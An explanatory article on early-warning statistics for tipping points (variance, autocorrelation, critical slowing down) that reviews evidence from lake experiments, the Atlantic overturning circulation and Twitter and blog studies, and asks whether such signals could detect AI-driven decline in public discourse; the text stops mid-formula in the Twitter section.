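# Can early-warning signals for tipping points detect AI-driven decline in public discourse?

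## How early warnings of tipping points work

A tipping point is a threshold past which a small further change moves a system to a different state. An early-warning signal is a statistic that should change before the system passes that threshold. Ecologists and climate scientists compute these signals from records of lakes, vegetation and ocean currents. They mostly track how widely a quantity fluctuates and how closely each measurement resembles the one before it. The theory depends very little on what the system consists of, so researchers have also tried the signals on financial markets, the brain activity of epileptic patients and messages people post online.

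Public discourse is an obvious candidate for this kind of warning. AI systems rank, summarise and write more and more of what people read. If this slowly weakens people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, each year's change may be too small to notice, especially since people would need that same ability to notice it. The decline might be hard to undo by the time it was obvious, so it would be useful to know whether statistics could detect it earlier.

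Collective epistemics means the ways a society produces, checks, shares and corrects beliefs, through newsrooms, laboratories, courts, encyclopaedias and ordinary argument. Errors enter all the time, even in good periods, so researchers can look for early warning in how quickly errors disappear, for example how long a false rumour keeps circulating after someone has refuted it.

Discussions of a collapse in discourse tend to conflate a slow decline, an abrupt shift and an irreversible shift. Dakos (2011), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, a doctoral thesis on early warnings, distinguishes them by how a system responds when outside conditions change smoothly. An elastic band stretches when pulled and regains its shape when released. A slow decline in discourse could be similar, getting a little worse each year and recovering once the cause has gone. In an abrupt shift, a small change in conditions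 around some level produces a disproportionate change in the system, though the system may still return to its old state along the same path if conditions are reversed. An irreversible shift involves hysteresis, so returning the cause to its level at the threshold does not undo the shift.

Shallow lakes are the best-documented example. Underwater plants keep the water clear and clear water lets the plants grow, so a lake can stay clear while its load of nutrients rises. Past a certain load the plants give way and the water turns turbid, and loose sediment then keeps new plants from settling. Cutting the nutrients back to the level at which the lake turned will not clear it. The load has to fall further, to a second threshold, and the gap between the two thresholds is the hysteresis. (A loss can also be hard to reverse without any threshold, as when a newspaper closes and its reporters find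 other work. The theory of early warnings does not cover that.)

### A ball in a valley

Most explanations of the theory start with a ball in a valley, including the one in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024), which reviews about twenty years of studies. The ball's position represents the state of the system. Small shocks keep pushing the ball, and the slope of the valley walls represents the feedbacks that bring it back. As conditions worsen, the valley becomes shallower and the ball takes longer to return from a shock of the same size. At the tipping point, the valley disappears and the ball rolls into another one.

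The simplest equation that behaves this way is

dx/dt = m − x² + noise

where x is the state, m is an outside condition that slowly falls, and the noise consists of small random shocks of strength s. Leave the noise out for a moment. While m is positive, x stops changing at two values, √m and −√m. Just above √m, x² exceeds m and x falls back; just below, x rises. So √m is the floor of the valley. At −√m any displacement grows, which makes it the hilltop at the valley's edge. As m falls the floor and the hilltop approach each other, at m = 0 they meet, and below zero x runs downward without limit. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation.

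Few real systems follow an equation this short, but many resemble it near a threshold. *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity* (Kuehn, Martens and Romero, 2013), a study of Twitter messages, gives the mathematical reason. When changing a single condition makes a smooth system's steady state lose stability, this generically happens through either a fold or a Hopf bifurcation, in which the steady state gives way to oscillation. Near a fold, the system's equations reduce to the one above plus small corrections.

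That equation has only one stable state, so showing hysteresis requires a slightly longer equation, such as dx/dt = h + x − x³. If x starts in the upper stable state and h falls, that state vanishes at h ≈ −0.385 and x drops from 0.58 to −1.15. Raising h slightly above −0.385 does not bring x back up, because the lower state persists until h rises past +0.385.

### Critical slowing down

Suppose a shock moves the ball from √m to √m + y, with y small. Then

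dy/dt = m − (√m + y)² = −2√m·y − y²

For small y the last term is negligible, which leaves dy/dt = −ky with k = 2√m. The displacement shrinks as exp(−kt), so k is the recovery rate. As m falls to zero, so does k, and the system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down.

The idea of using slow recovery as a general warning sign came from work in several fields. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues brought this work together in 2009 in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, the founding review of the subject. The most direct test would be to push a system gently and time its return. They pointed out that this is impractical for most natural systems, but shocks arrive constantly anyway, and slow recovery affects the resulting fluctuations in detectable ways. Their review already included people's attitudes, which depend on the attitudes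 of their peers, among the coupled systems in which sharp transitions may occur.

Two of those marks follow from k. Shocks add to the variance of y at the rate s², while recovery removes it at 2k times the variance. The two balance when

variance = s²/(2k)

Now take measurements a time Δt apart. Between one and the next, the existing displacement shrinks by a factor of exp(−k·Δt), and the new shocks bear no relation to it. The lag-1 autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between each value of a series and the value one step before, is therefore

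autocorrelation = exp(−k·Δt)

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, use the same pair of formulas for an ocean current. With s = 0.1 and Δt = 0.5 they give:

| | m = 1 | m = 0.25 | m = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate k | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Time for a disturbance to halve | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.73 |
| Variance | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.0125 |
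| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Floor to hilltop, in standard deviations | 40 | 14 | 3.6 |

Variance rises fivefold and autocorrelation more than doubles, although the shocks don't change. But much of the rise comes late, since m has already lost three quarters of its value by the time the variance doubles. At m = 1, a random escape over the hilltop is virtually impossible. At m = 0.04, in the bottom row, the average wait for one is roughly 130 time units, according to a formula from Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, so a noisy system will often tip before m reaches zero.

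### From a record to a warning

A researcher with real data does not know m, k or s, and usually has only one series of measurements. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues set out the usual procedure in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (2012). They demonstrated it on a simulated stock of vegetation under slowly rising grazing, which collapsed at about step 970 of 1,000. They cut the series off just before the collapse and checked that it had no gaps, because filling gaps by interpolation can create correlations that were never in the system.

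The next step is detrending, which removes the slow trend from a series so that only the fluctuations around it remain. A trend inflates both statistics even when the system is not losing stability, since neighbouring values in a steadily climbing series resemble each other whatever the recovery rate. The fold equation also has a trend, because the valley floor moves from 1 to 0.2 over the worked example. Dakos and colleagues fitted a smooth curve with a bandwidth of a tenth of the series and subtracted it. Choosing the curve takes some judgement, because a stiff curve leaves part of the trend behind and a very flexible one removes the slow fluctuations that carry the signal.

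They then chose a rolling window of 485 points, half the length of the series. A rolling window is a stretch of fixed length that moves along the series so that a statistic can be recomputed at each step. Estimates are noisy if the window is too short, and the change is blurred if it is too long. In their review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) suggest at least 30 to 50 observations per window, with half the record as a common starting point.

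The result is a new series of variances or autocorrelations, and the last step is to check whether it rises. Researchers usually measure this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of all pairs of points in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. A tau of 1 means the series rises at every step, and 0 means it has no overall trend. In the simulated collapse, autocorrelation after detrending had a tau of 0.94.

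A high tau is weaker evidence than it looks. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so an indicator drifts up or down for long stretches even in a stable system. The textbook significance test for tau assumes independent points, so, as *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) points out, any large enough data set yields a significant result, whether or not a signal exists. Dakos and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a simple stationary model to the detrended data, generating 1,000 artificial series from it, and counting how many had a tau at least as high as the real one. They also repeated the analysis across many window lengths and bandwidths to see whether the trend held.

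Two other common signals are skewness and flickering. Skewness, the lopsidedness of the fluctuations, can change because the ball spends more time on the side of the valley nearer the hilltop, where the slope is gentler. Flickering is a brief jump into the other valley and back, which large shocks can cause once the hill between them is low. Flickering can produce a different pattern from slowing down. *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition* describes a lake where variance rose but autocorrelation fell, starting 10 to 30 years before the lake changed state.

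### Three routes to tipping

The theory applies to systems that lose stability gradually, but systems can also tip in other ways. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguished three routes in *Tipping points in open systems*. The theory covers bifurcation-induced tipping, the fold, in which a slowly changing condition flattens the valley until it disappears.

In noise-induced tipping, shocks push the ball over the hilltop while the valley is still there. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes treat a single large external shock, such as a megafire in a forest, as a separate category. In either case, the recovery rate need not change beforehand, so the statistics may give no warning. In practice, gradual change and random shocks act together, because a shallower valley makes it more likely that a shock will push the ball out.

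Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change too fast for the system to follow, even though they never cross a threshold level. Ashwin and colleagues show this with a version of the fold equation in which m is fixed, so the valley never becomes shallower, but the whole landscape slides sideways at a speed r, with the hilltop coming up behind the ball. If r is less than m, the ball trails a little behind the valley floor but stays in the valley. If r is greater than m, the hilltop overtakes the ball.

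Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes hold that slowing down does not occur before rate-induced tipping, while Dakos and colleagues allow in their 2024 review that some early warning could occur. The sliding valley suggests that both can be right. The ball returns to its resting place in the moving landscape at a rate of 2√(m − r). If the valley's speed increases gradually over a long period, recovery slows as it does at an ordinary fold, but if the speed jumps, no gradual change comes first. This distinction may matter a good deal for discourse because AI products can reach very large numbers of people within months.

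### What the theory assumes

Even on the gradual route, the formulas hold only under conditions that are easier to defend for a lake than for public discourse.

The driver must change slowly compared with the system's own recovery, so that each window contains many recoveries while the driver hardly moves. Ashwin and colleagues remark that nothing guarantees this difference in speed in a given system. It must disappear near the threshold, because recovery there becomes slower than any steady drift. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculated how short the usable period can be. In their model, the driver takes 110 years to reach its threshold, and the window holds 50 years of monthly values. A rise in variance becomes statistically detectable only when about 47 years remain. Over the last 16 years or so, the average wait for a random escape is shorter than the window, which leaves around three decades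 in which the signal is both detectable and useful. Autocorrelation needs longer windows than variance does.

The shocks must be small, and their character must stay the same. In the worked example, raising s from 0.1 to 0.22 while m stays at 1 multiplies the variance by about five, as the approach to the threshold did. Autocorrelation would remain at 0.37, which is one reason researchers want to see both statistics rise. This check fails if the shocks start to last longer, because autocorrelation then rises too. Global Tipping Points (2023), an assessment of tipping in climate and society, proposes computing the same statistics on the drivers, such as rainfall when the system is a forest. A change of measuring instrument can also mislead, since a newer satellite sensor with less error will raise autocorrelation and lower variance even if nothing changes on the ground.

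The measured variable also has to depend on the feedback that is failing. If a valley flattens along its length while its side walls stay steep, the ball's sideways movements won't reveal the change. Climate scientists face this problem with the Atlantic circulation. According to *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025), some models show no warning in the strength of the circulation before it collapses. In another model, variance and autocorrelation each rose at certain latitudes, but the latitudes differed.

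Both statistics can also fall as a transition approaches. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe cases where this happens because changing conditions narrow the valley instead of flattening it, which steepens its walls and speeds up recovery. Unless a model of the system predicts the direction, a researcher should test for a trend either way.

A rising trend also does not show what kind of change is coming. Scheffer and colleagues noted that the signals can appear, less markedly, before thresholds that involve no second stable state. The statistics can therefore show at best that recovery is slowing, not that a change would be hard to reverse. Global Tipping Points requires independent evidence that a system can tip before anyone treats its statistics as a warning of tipping.

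### How to score an alarm

The false-positive rate is the share of cases without a coming transition that still set off an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of real transitions that an alarm precedes. A researcher who raises the alarm at a lower tau will catch more transitions but also raise more false alarms.

The area under the curve (AUC) of sensitivity plotted against false-positive rate measures an indicator's performance across all possible cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen series from before a transition shows a stronger signal than a randomly chosen series from a stable system, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* applied this approach by fitting two models to each record, one stable and one drifting towards a fold, and simulating 500 series from each. Common indicators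 had high error rates in distinguishing the two, even though the set-up favoured them.

The AUC does not depend on the base rate, which is how often the event happens. Suppose that 10 lakes in 1,000 are about to turn turbid, and that an indicator has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It will flag 8 of the 10 lakes in danger and 99 of the 990 safe ones, so 99 of its 107 alarms will be false.

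Estimating a false-positive rate requires records of systems that did not tip, and for a long time few researchers studied them. The 2012 paper criticized tests of the signals for concentrating on examples already known to be approaching a transition. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes made much the same criticism in 2026 and explained why choosing examples this way biases the results. A system that tips partly by chance tends to have unusually large fluctuations just beforehand, so a researcher who studies only systems that tipped may find rising variance even where recovery never slowed.

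## Lakes and the Atlantic circulation: how reliable the signals have been

The best evidence that the signals work outside computer simulations comes from lakes that ecologists pushed towards a shift. The ecologists knew conditions were changing because they caused the change, and they could compare each lake with a neighbouring one they left alone. Records of lakes and oceans that nobody manipulated offer neither advantage, and the signals have been much less reliable there.

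### Experiments on whole lakes

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) report the best-known experiment in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*. It compared two lakes, which the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* identifies as six-acre Peter Lake and nearby Paul Lake. Small fish dominated Peter Lake and ate the water fleas, which eat algae. The team slowly added largemouth bass, which eat small fish, expecting the whole food web to reorganise. Peter began with 39 adult bass. The team added 12 in July 2008 and 30 more in two batches the next summer, when the bass also produced about 1,280 young. Bass already dominated Paul Lake's food web, so it showed roughly what Peter would become. Paul also shared Peter's weather, so a storm or a heatwave should have affected both lakes.

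Sensors measured chlorophyll, which tracks the amount of algae, every five minutes. The team computed the usual statistics from the previous 28 days of daily values. For most of the 2009 season and the first part of 2010, variance was much higher in Peter Lake than in Paul Lake. In July 2009, the estimated recovery rate in Peter was close to zero and autocorrelation was close to one. By mid-August 2010, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of plankton and chlorophyll. The warnings therefore came more than a year before the shift was complete.

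The warning signals appeared after the shift had begun. The food web was already reorganising in 2009, and Carpenter and colleagues describe the signals as visible during a transition. They designed the experiment to make the signals easier to detect, by pushing the lake slowly and sampling it very often. They did not test whether anyone could have stopped the shift after the first alarm.

A later trial tested that. Samarrai (2017), in *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*, describes how a team led by Michael Pace of the University of Virginia gradually added nutrients to a Michigan lake and stopped once its readings crossed preset limits. Algae soon declined to about the level of a lake that received no nutrients. A third lake, which the team kept enriching, developed a large bloom. Pace said the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom. Carpenter, a co-author,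 told PBS Wisconsin's *Study shows possible way to head off algal blooms* that it came two to about six weeks ahead, compared with a few days for earlier forecasts.

The third lake is important because when someone acts on an alarm and nothing happens afterward, only a lake where nobody acted can show whether the alarm was false. Even so, the experiment saved only one lake, on one occasion. Because the algae declined quickly, it is also unclear whether that lake had been close to a threshold with hysteresis. A lake that simply grows more algae when given more nutrients would recover in the same way.

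Further enrichments have given less consistent results. Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues summarised six of them in *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (2017). Five ended in a bloom. At least one indicator rose before the peak in all but one case, but the lead time ranged from 1 to 61 days. Requiring only one indicator to rise is also a lenient test, because the team tracked both standard deviation and autocorrelation in several measurements, and the more series a researcher watches, the more likely one is to rise by chance.

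*Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* (2022) measured the risk of false alarms by pooling experiments with and without added nutrients. Alarms based on standard deviation were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent when a lake was being pushed towards a bloom as when it was not. The share of alarms that would be true also depends on how often blooms occur. For autocorrelation, no measured variable produced more true alarms than false ones. Comparing different places within the lake at one time, instead of one place over time, gave little or no warning.

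Stronger shocks can raise variance without raising autocorrelation, and a growing population of algae may fluctuate more because there is more of it. Standard deviation may therefore be useful for predicting blooms without showing that recovery has slowed. In that case, its success in lakes would be little evidence that it works in systems with different biology or no biology at all.

Algal blooms seem harder to predict in lakes already rich in nutrients. In preliminary results, Dzialowski, Hartnett and Harris (2020), in *Detection and early warning indicators of cyanobacterial blooms in eutrophic reservoirs*, found that warnings generally came only a day or two ahead, with many false positives. Tassone, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Ecosystem metabolism as an early warning indicator of lake algal blooms*, had better results with monitoring data from eight American lakes, where indicators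 based on the lakes' production and use of oxygen and carbon preceded 86% of blooms. But water temperature and chlorophyll, which are easier to measure, contributed more to prediction, and setting a threshold for the indicator gave fewer false alarms than looking for a rising trend with Kendall's tau.

### Missed shifts and false alarms

Outside an experiment, a researcher usually has only one record and no second lake for comparison. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings examined what can be concluded from a single record, using the simulations from a stable and a drifting model described earlier. Their three records were a simulated population under growing stress, a laboratory population of water fleas that experimenters drove towards a crash, and a section of Antarctic ice core from before an abrupt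 climate change.

They compared two indicators, the trend in variance (measured with Kendall's tau) and how much better the drifting model fitted the series than the stable one.

| Record | Measurements | Crashes caught at 5% false positives, by variance | Crashes caught at 5% false positives, by model fit | False positives when catching 90% of crashes, by variance | False positives when catching 90% of crashes, by model fit |
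|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

An indicator that detects 5% of crashes at a false-positive rate of 5% is no better than chance. Variance did about that badly on both real records, although its tau had looked persuasive (0.72 for the water fleas and 0.93 for the ice core). In a perfectly stable simulated population, autocorrelation reached a tau of 0.7 by chance.

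Fitting a model usually did better, and the ice core suggests it can do very well with enough data. But the perfect score may overstate the method's reliability, because Boettiger and Hastings tested it on series generated by the same two models it was choosing between, and a real climate may not resemble either.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Most early tests of the signals used past collapses, because everyone agrees that those collapses happened. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* why this is a biased sample.

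The name comes from the law. In a 1968 California case, a mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The lower courts convicted a man who matched it. But in a city of millions, several people might match, so a person who matches could well be innocent even though any given innocent person is very unlikely to match. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

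In any given year, random shocks have a very small chance of pushing a stable system over its threshold. A researcher who looks for sudden shifts in long records will still find some that happened this way, because searching for shifts selects for these rare cases. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept all conditions constant, so no threshold was approaching, but the population still collapsed in 266 runs. They cut off each series just before the collapse and computed variance and autocorrelation in the usual way. Many showed a much stronger upward trend than the runs that survived, even though the same equations and settings produced both.

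This happens because the further a population falls below its normal size, the harder the system pulls it back, so it can reach the threshold only through a quick run of chance losses. Successive values in such a run are similar, which raises autocorrelation, and far from the average, which raises variance. Both statistics rise if the run fills a good part of the last window.

Boettiger and Hastings do not count these alarms as correct, even though the populations did collapse, because each population was still likely to recover when the alarm was raised. Most falls of that size end in recovery, and a forecaster would have raised the alarm for those too. In their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they state explicitly that any large chance fluctuation can mislead in this way, whether or not it ends in a shift.

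Ending the series earlier would remove the bias only if researchers knew where the undisturbed system would have settled, and they generally do not. Fitting the drifting model helped in this simulation, with no significant drift detected in any of the 266 runs, but Boettiger and Hastings warn against assuming that this method is immune to the bias. The reliable remedy is a replicated experiment in which researchers count every system, not only those that collapsed. Researchers who test the signals on famous breakdowns of public trust face the same bias and have fewer replicates.

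### Nine lakes that nobody manipulated

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, avoided this bias by including many series without a transition. They collected separate records of plant and animal plankton from nine lakes, including Windermere in England and Lake Kinneret in Israel, and first tested each of the 18 records for a critical transition. To qualify, a record had to show a sudden break over time, a matching break when plotted against temperature and nutrients, and values that clustered around two levels, with some sign of hysteresis. Most sudden changes failed at least one of these tests, and only four records qualified. In Lake Washington, only the plant plankton record qualified.

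The team then tested the signals on 44 time series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. They tried several methods of detrending and removing seasonal cycles, and kept whichever gave the most correct predictions in the lakes that had tipped. This biases the test in the signals' favour, since nobody could make that choice before the event.

The standard method, which tracks a single series in a rolling window, was right 29% of the time with yearly data. The best method combined data on many species and used an expanding window, which keeps all past data and raises an alarm when the indicator rises far enough above its past values. It was right 71% of the time with yearly data and 59% with monthly data. The 95% interval for the yearly figure runs from 47% to 87%, so even this method may do no better than chance.

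A method can detect most transitions and still raise too many false alarms. The study also tested EWSNet, a neural network trained on simulated transitions. One version detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data, but it also raised an alarm for 80% of the series without one. A second version, trained on rescaled data, had the opposite problem and detected only 12% of transitions. The most balanced indicator, which is based on the mixture of species whose fluctuations are most persistent, detected 62% of transitions in monthly data and raised false alarms for 51% of the series without one.

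This may not have been a fair test of the theory. The series were short, with a median of 17 years, and the 44 positive series came from only four transitions. O'Brien and colleagues also applied the signals to every kind of plankton they had, although some kinds reveal slowing down much better than others. But somebody monitoring a real lake would face all of these difficulties too. The lake studies also disagree on which indicator to trust. Among the single-series statistics in rolling windows, autocorrelation was the most reliable guide to critical transitions in this study, but in the nutrient experiments it was the one that failed.

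### Signals where nothing tips

Some false alarms are systematic rather than random. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, simulated twelve ordinary curves of growth and decay that cannot tip, such as exponential growth and logistic decline, and added two kinds of random noise to each. In 11 of the 24 combinations, standard deviation and autocorrelation both rose clearly and stayed high to the end.

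The trend is the cause, and the quadratic curve shows how large its effect can be. The curve rises from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps, and each window holds 500 of them. In the first window the curve hardly moves, so the window contains only noise, with a variance of 0.0001. In the last window the curve climbs by nearly 0.1, which adds about 0.0008 to the variance. The measured variance therefore grows about ninefold, and autocorrelation rises from roughly zero to about 0.9, although the noise has not changed and there is no recovery that could have slowed.

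Jäger and Füllsack found that detrending removed all 11 false signals, whichever method they used, while rescaling the data alone removed none. Their real-world example was global surface temperature, where both statistics rise in the raw record but stop rising once the warming trend is removed. A series that counts users, posts or articles on a growing platform will often have a similar shape. Detrending makes the mistake easy to avoid in principle, but it works less well when the trend bends in ways that a simple curve cannot follow.

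The test that researchers apply after detrending is a second source of false alarms. Overlapping windows invalidate the textbook test for Kendall's tau. Two other versions correct for autocorrelated data, and a practical guide from 2022 recommended one of them for early-warning work. Gamot, Thibeau-Sutre and Van Dooren (2026), in *On the robustness of Mann-Kendall tests used to forecast critical transitions*, checked all three on stable simulated systems. With the usual window of half the record, the false-positive rate was more than 50% instead of the intended 5%.

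A record of 100 points shows why. The first window covers points 1 to 50 and the last covers 51 to 100, with 49 windows in between. The 51 resulting values of the indicator contain little more information than two separate estimates, one for each half of the record. Two such estimates almost always differ by chance, and the windows between them turn that difference into a smooth rise or fall. In the simulations, tau therefore tended to be strongly positive or strongly negative, and was rarely near zero. The type of bifurcation, the indicator and the length of the record made little difference. Moving the window in larger steps lowered the error rate but left it well above 5%.

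Gamot and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using these tests for early warnings. The main alternative is to compare the real series with simulated stable ones, as described in the previous section. Because the simulated series go through the same overlapping windows, the overlap no longer biases the result. The false-positive rate is then close to the chosen level, provided that the stable model describes the system properly, including the kind of noise in it.

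Even a perfect test of this kind answers only whether the system has been stable, and, as noted earlier, recovery can slow where there is no second stable state to tip into. Kéfi and colleagues established this in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* (2013), and a small equation is enough to see it:

dx/dt = h − 0.2x − x³

This system has exactly one resting state for every value of h, so it cannot tip and has no hysteresis. Its recovery rate is k = 0.2 + 3x². At h = 1.2 it rests at x = 1, where k is 3.2. As h falls to zero, the resting state moves to x = 0, where k is only 0.2. If the shocks are small, variance rises about sixteenfold, and autocorrelation rises too. As h becomes negative, x keeps falling and recovery speeds up again. Raising h takes the system back along the same path. The signals correctly indicate that recovery slowed, but someone who read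 them as a warning of irreversible collapse would have been wrong.

### What the published record can show

In contrast to these results, the most comprehensive survey of real cases, a 2024 review by Dakos and colleagues, reported that most early warnings performed positively in the majority of case studies. The team searched for studies published between 2004 and early 2023 that mentioned both an early warning and a tipping point, or a similar term, and selected the empirical ones from the 887 publications they found.

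This finding is compatible with the poor results above, because the studies in the survey were not a random sample of attempts. Many examined systems already known to have shifted, which makes them vulnerable to the prosecutor's fallacy. Jäger and Füllsack add that researchers rarely publish studies that fail to find a signal. Suppose that 100 teams examine stable systems with a test that finds a false trend half the time. About half of those trends will point upward, so about 25 teams will find a rising indicator by chance. If all 25 publish but only one in ten of the others does, the literature will contain about 25 successes and 7 or 8 failures. More than three quarters of the published studies would then be positive, although no system was near a threshold.

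These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many null results remain unpublished. The whole-lake experiments also show that some positive results are real. But the share of studies with positive results cannot be used to estimate either sensitivity or the false-positive rate. Estimating those requires studies like the one by O'Brien and colleagues, who decided in advance to count the systems that did not shift.

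### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. Some models have a second state in which it is far weaker, and a shift to that state would cool much of Europe and move tropical rainfall. There is only one such circulation, so researchers cannot experiment on it or compare replicates. Instruments have measured its strength continuously across the Atlantic only since 2004, so the record is too short for early-warning analyses that use windows spanning decades. Researchers therefore use proxies, mainly the surface temperature of the ocean south of Greenland, where the circulation delivers heat.

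In *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, Boers (2021) examined eight such proxies, some based on temperature and some on salinity. All eight showed a significant loss of stability over the past century. Boers estimated the recovery rate with a method that allows for autocorrelated shocks, which guards against one of the errors described earlier. He concluded that the circulation may have moved close to a critical transition but gave no date.

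In 2023, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated when the Atlantic circulation would tip. They took the temperature record from 1870 to 2020, corrected it for global warming, and fitted a fold model in which the driver moves towards its threshold at a constant pace. Extrapolating from that fit gave a tipping time around 2057, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095. The range covers only the uncertainty that remains if the model and the data are right. It leaves out the chance that the circulation has no fold, that the driver will speed up or slow down, or that the temperature record reflects something other than the circulation.

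Changes in data quality can also produce false warning signals. Ships took few readings in the nineteenth century and many more later, and the people who compile the data sets estimate the missing values statistically. These estimates are usually too smooth, so variance can rise over the decades merely because real readings replace them. Random measurement error also lowers the measured autocorrelation. If the true value is 0.6 and the error increases the variance by half, the measured value will be 0.4, and it will rise towards 0.6 as the instruments improve.

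Ben-Yami and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints of the Atlantic Overturning Circulation*, carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation. They found that gap-filling can create a false sign of slowing down in some cases, but the signs in the North Atlantic remained significant. The estimated tipping date was less robust. In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024), Ben-Yami and colleagues repeated the extrapolation with other data sets and proxies, and the estimates ranged from 2050 to 8065. Boers is a co-author of both papers, so these doubts do not come only from researchers who reject the signals.

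None of this shows that the circulation is safe. There is reasonably good evidence that something in the North Atlantic has become slower to recover. The evidence that this reflects a change in the circulation itself is much weaker, and it does not support predicting when the circulation will tip. In ecology, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) similarly recommend treating signals computed in moving windows as a source of hypotheses to investigate, not as definitive predictors.

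### Choosing what to measure

An ocean has temperatures, salinities and currents at every point, and a lake has dozens of species. A system with that many variables can lose stability in one direction while it remains stable in all the others. The earlier picture of a valley that flattens only along its length can be put into numbers. Suppose a system has two independent modes of fluctuation, u and v, with recovery rates k₁ and k₂, and that a researcher measures a mixture of them, x = a·u + b·v. If shocks of strength s hit both modes, then

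variance of x = a²·s²/(2k₁) + b²·s²/(2k₂)

Let s be 0.1 and let k₁ fall from 2 to 0.4, as in the worked example of the previous section, while k₂ stays at 2. A researcher who measures u alone will see variance rise fivefold. If the measurement is mostly v, with a = 0.1 and b = 1, the variance rises by only 4%, too small a change for any realistic record to reveal, even though the tipping point is equally close.

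The signal can even reverse. If the change that weakens the first mode also doubles k₂, the variance of the second measurement falls by nearly half, and a researcher relying on that measurement would report that the system is growing more stable even though it is approaching its threshold.

Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found that the usual signals can be absent before a collapse even in fairly simple ecological models. They traced this to the directions in which the system fluctuates and recovers. The climate models in the previous section, where the signals depended on latitude, have the same problem.

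Measuring every variable only partly solves the problem. Each added variable is another chance of a false alarm, and O'Brien and colleagues found that methods combining many series were a modest improvement at best. With a good model of the system, researchers could identify the direction in which it is about to lose stability, and therefore which variable to watch. Boerlijst and colleagues note that researchers often learn this only after the collapse.

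## Twitter and blogs: signals before holidays and protest surges

No model of public discourse is good enough to show which variable would slow down first, so researchers looking for early warnings have used what platforms already record, such as the number of posts, the share of emotional words, and the popularity of a hashtag. Several studies found that the usual early-warning indicators changed before a protest or a holiday, but most of these changes have simpler explanations than a loss of resilience.

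### Blog posts before two unnamed events

Slater (2012), in *Early Warning Signals of Tipping-Points in Blog Posts*, analysed 11,417 posts from 102 blogs over 700 days, about 16 a day. Slater worked at the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, and withheld the place and dates because the data were sensitive. For each day, Slater calculated the percentages of positive and negative words.

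Subject-matter experts then identified two major tipping points, on days 529 and 696. Kuehn and colleagues later wrote that a sentiment score had defined these tipping points, but Slater credits the experts and notes that neither sentiment series spiked on those days. The blogs were therefore used to measure something outside them, presumably unrest, and only the experts' judgement supports the claim that it passed a threshold. The number of posts spiked on two other days, 447 and 642, but Slater set those aside as reactions to events such as the death of an important figure.

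Slater combined autocorrelation, skewness and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) into a single score. The score raised an alarm when it moved more than two standard deviations from its past average, in either direction. Because nobody knows the right window length, Slater tried 23 lengths between 30 and 250 days for the first event and 11 between 30 and 130 days for the second, and looked for times when many of them raised an alarm at once.

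Negative sentiment gave a warning about five weeks before the first event and 12 days before the second. The number of posts gave no warning before the first event but did before the second, 38 days ahead according to Slater's text and 17 according to a figure caption. Positive sentiment gave no warning before either event, though it produced peaks around days 180, 250 and 608, far from both. Slater matches the first two peaks to less significant events, but in most places some event will fall close to almost any date.

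Some of the warnings before the second event may also be start-up errors. Slater restarted the series on day 540, so a 130-day window gives its first value on day 670, less than four weeks before the event. Slater notes that the score usually crosses its limits in its first few steps, when it has few earlier values for comparison. With only two events and no estimate of the false-positive rate, the study showed little more than that the method can be applied to blogs.

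### Holidays on Twitter

Kuehn and colleagues chose events with known dates so that they didn't have to decide when a transition had happened. They used 476.5 million tweets from June to December 2009, which they estimated at 20 to 30% of all tweets in that period, and followed the hashtags #halloween, #thanksgiving and #xmas. For every hour, they divided each hashtag's count by the total number of tweets. They moved a 50-hour window along the series in steps of five hours, removed the linear trend within each window, and computed variance and lag-1 autocorrelation. Both rose before all three holidays.

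They also measured how steeply variance rose. Close to a transition at time t_c, theory predicts

variance ∝ (t_c − t)^α

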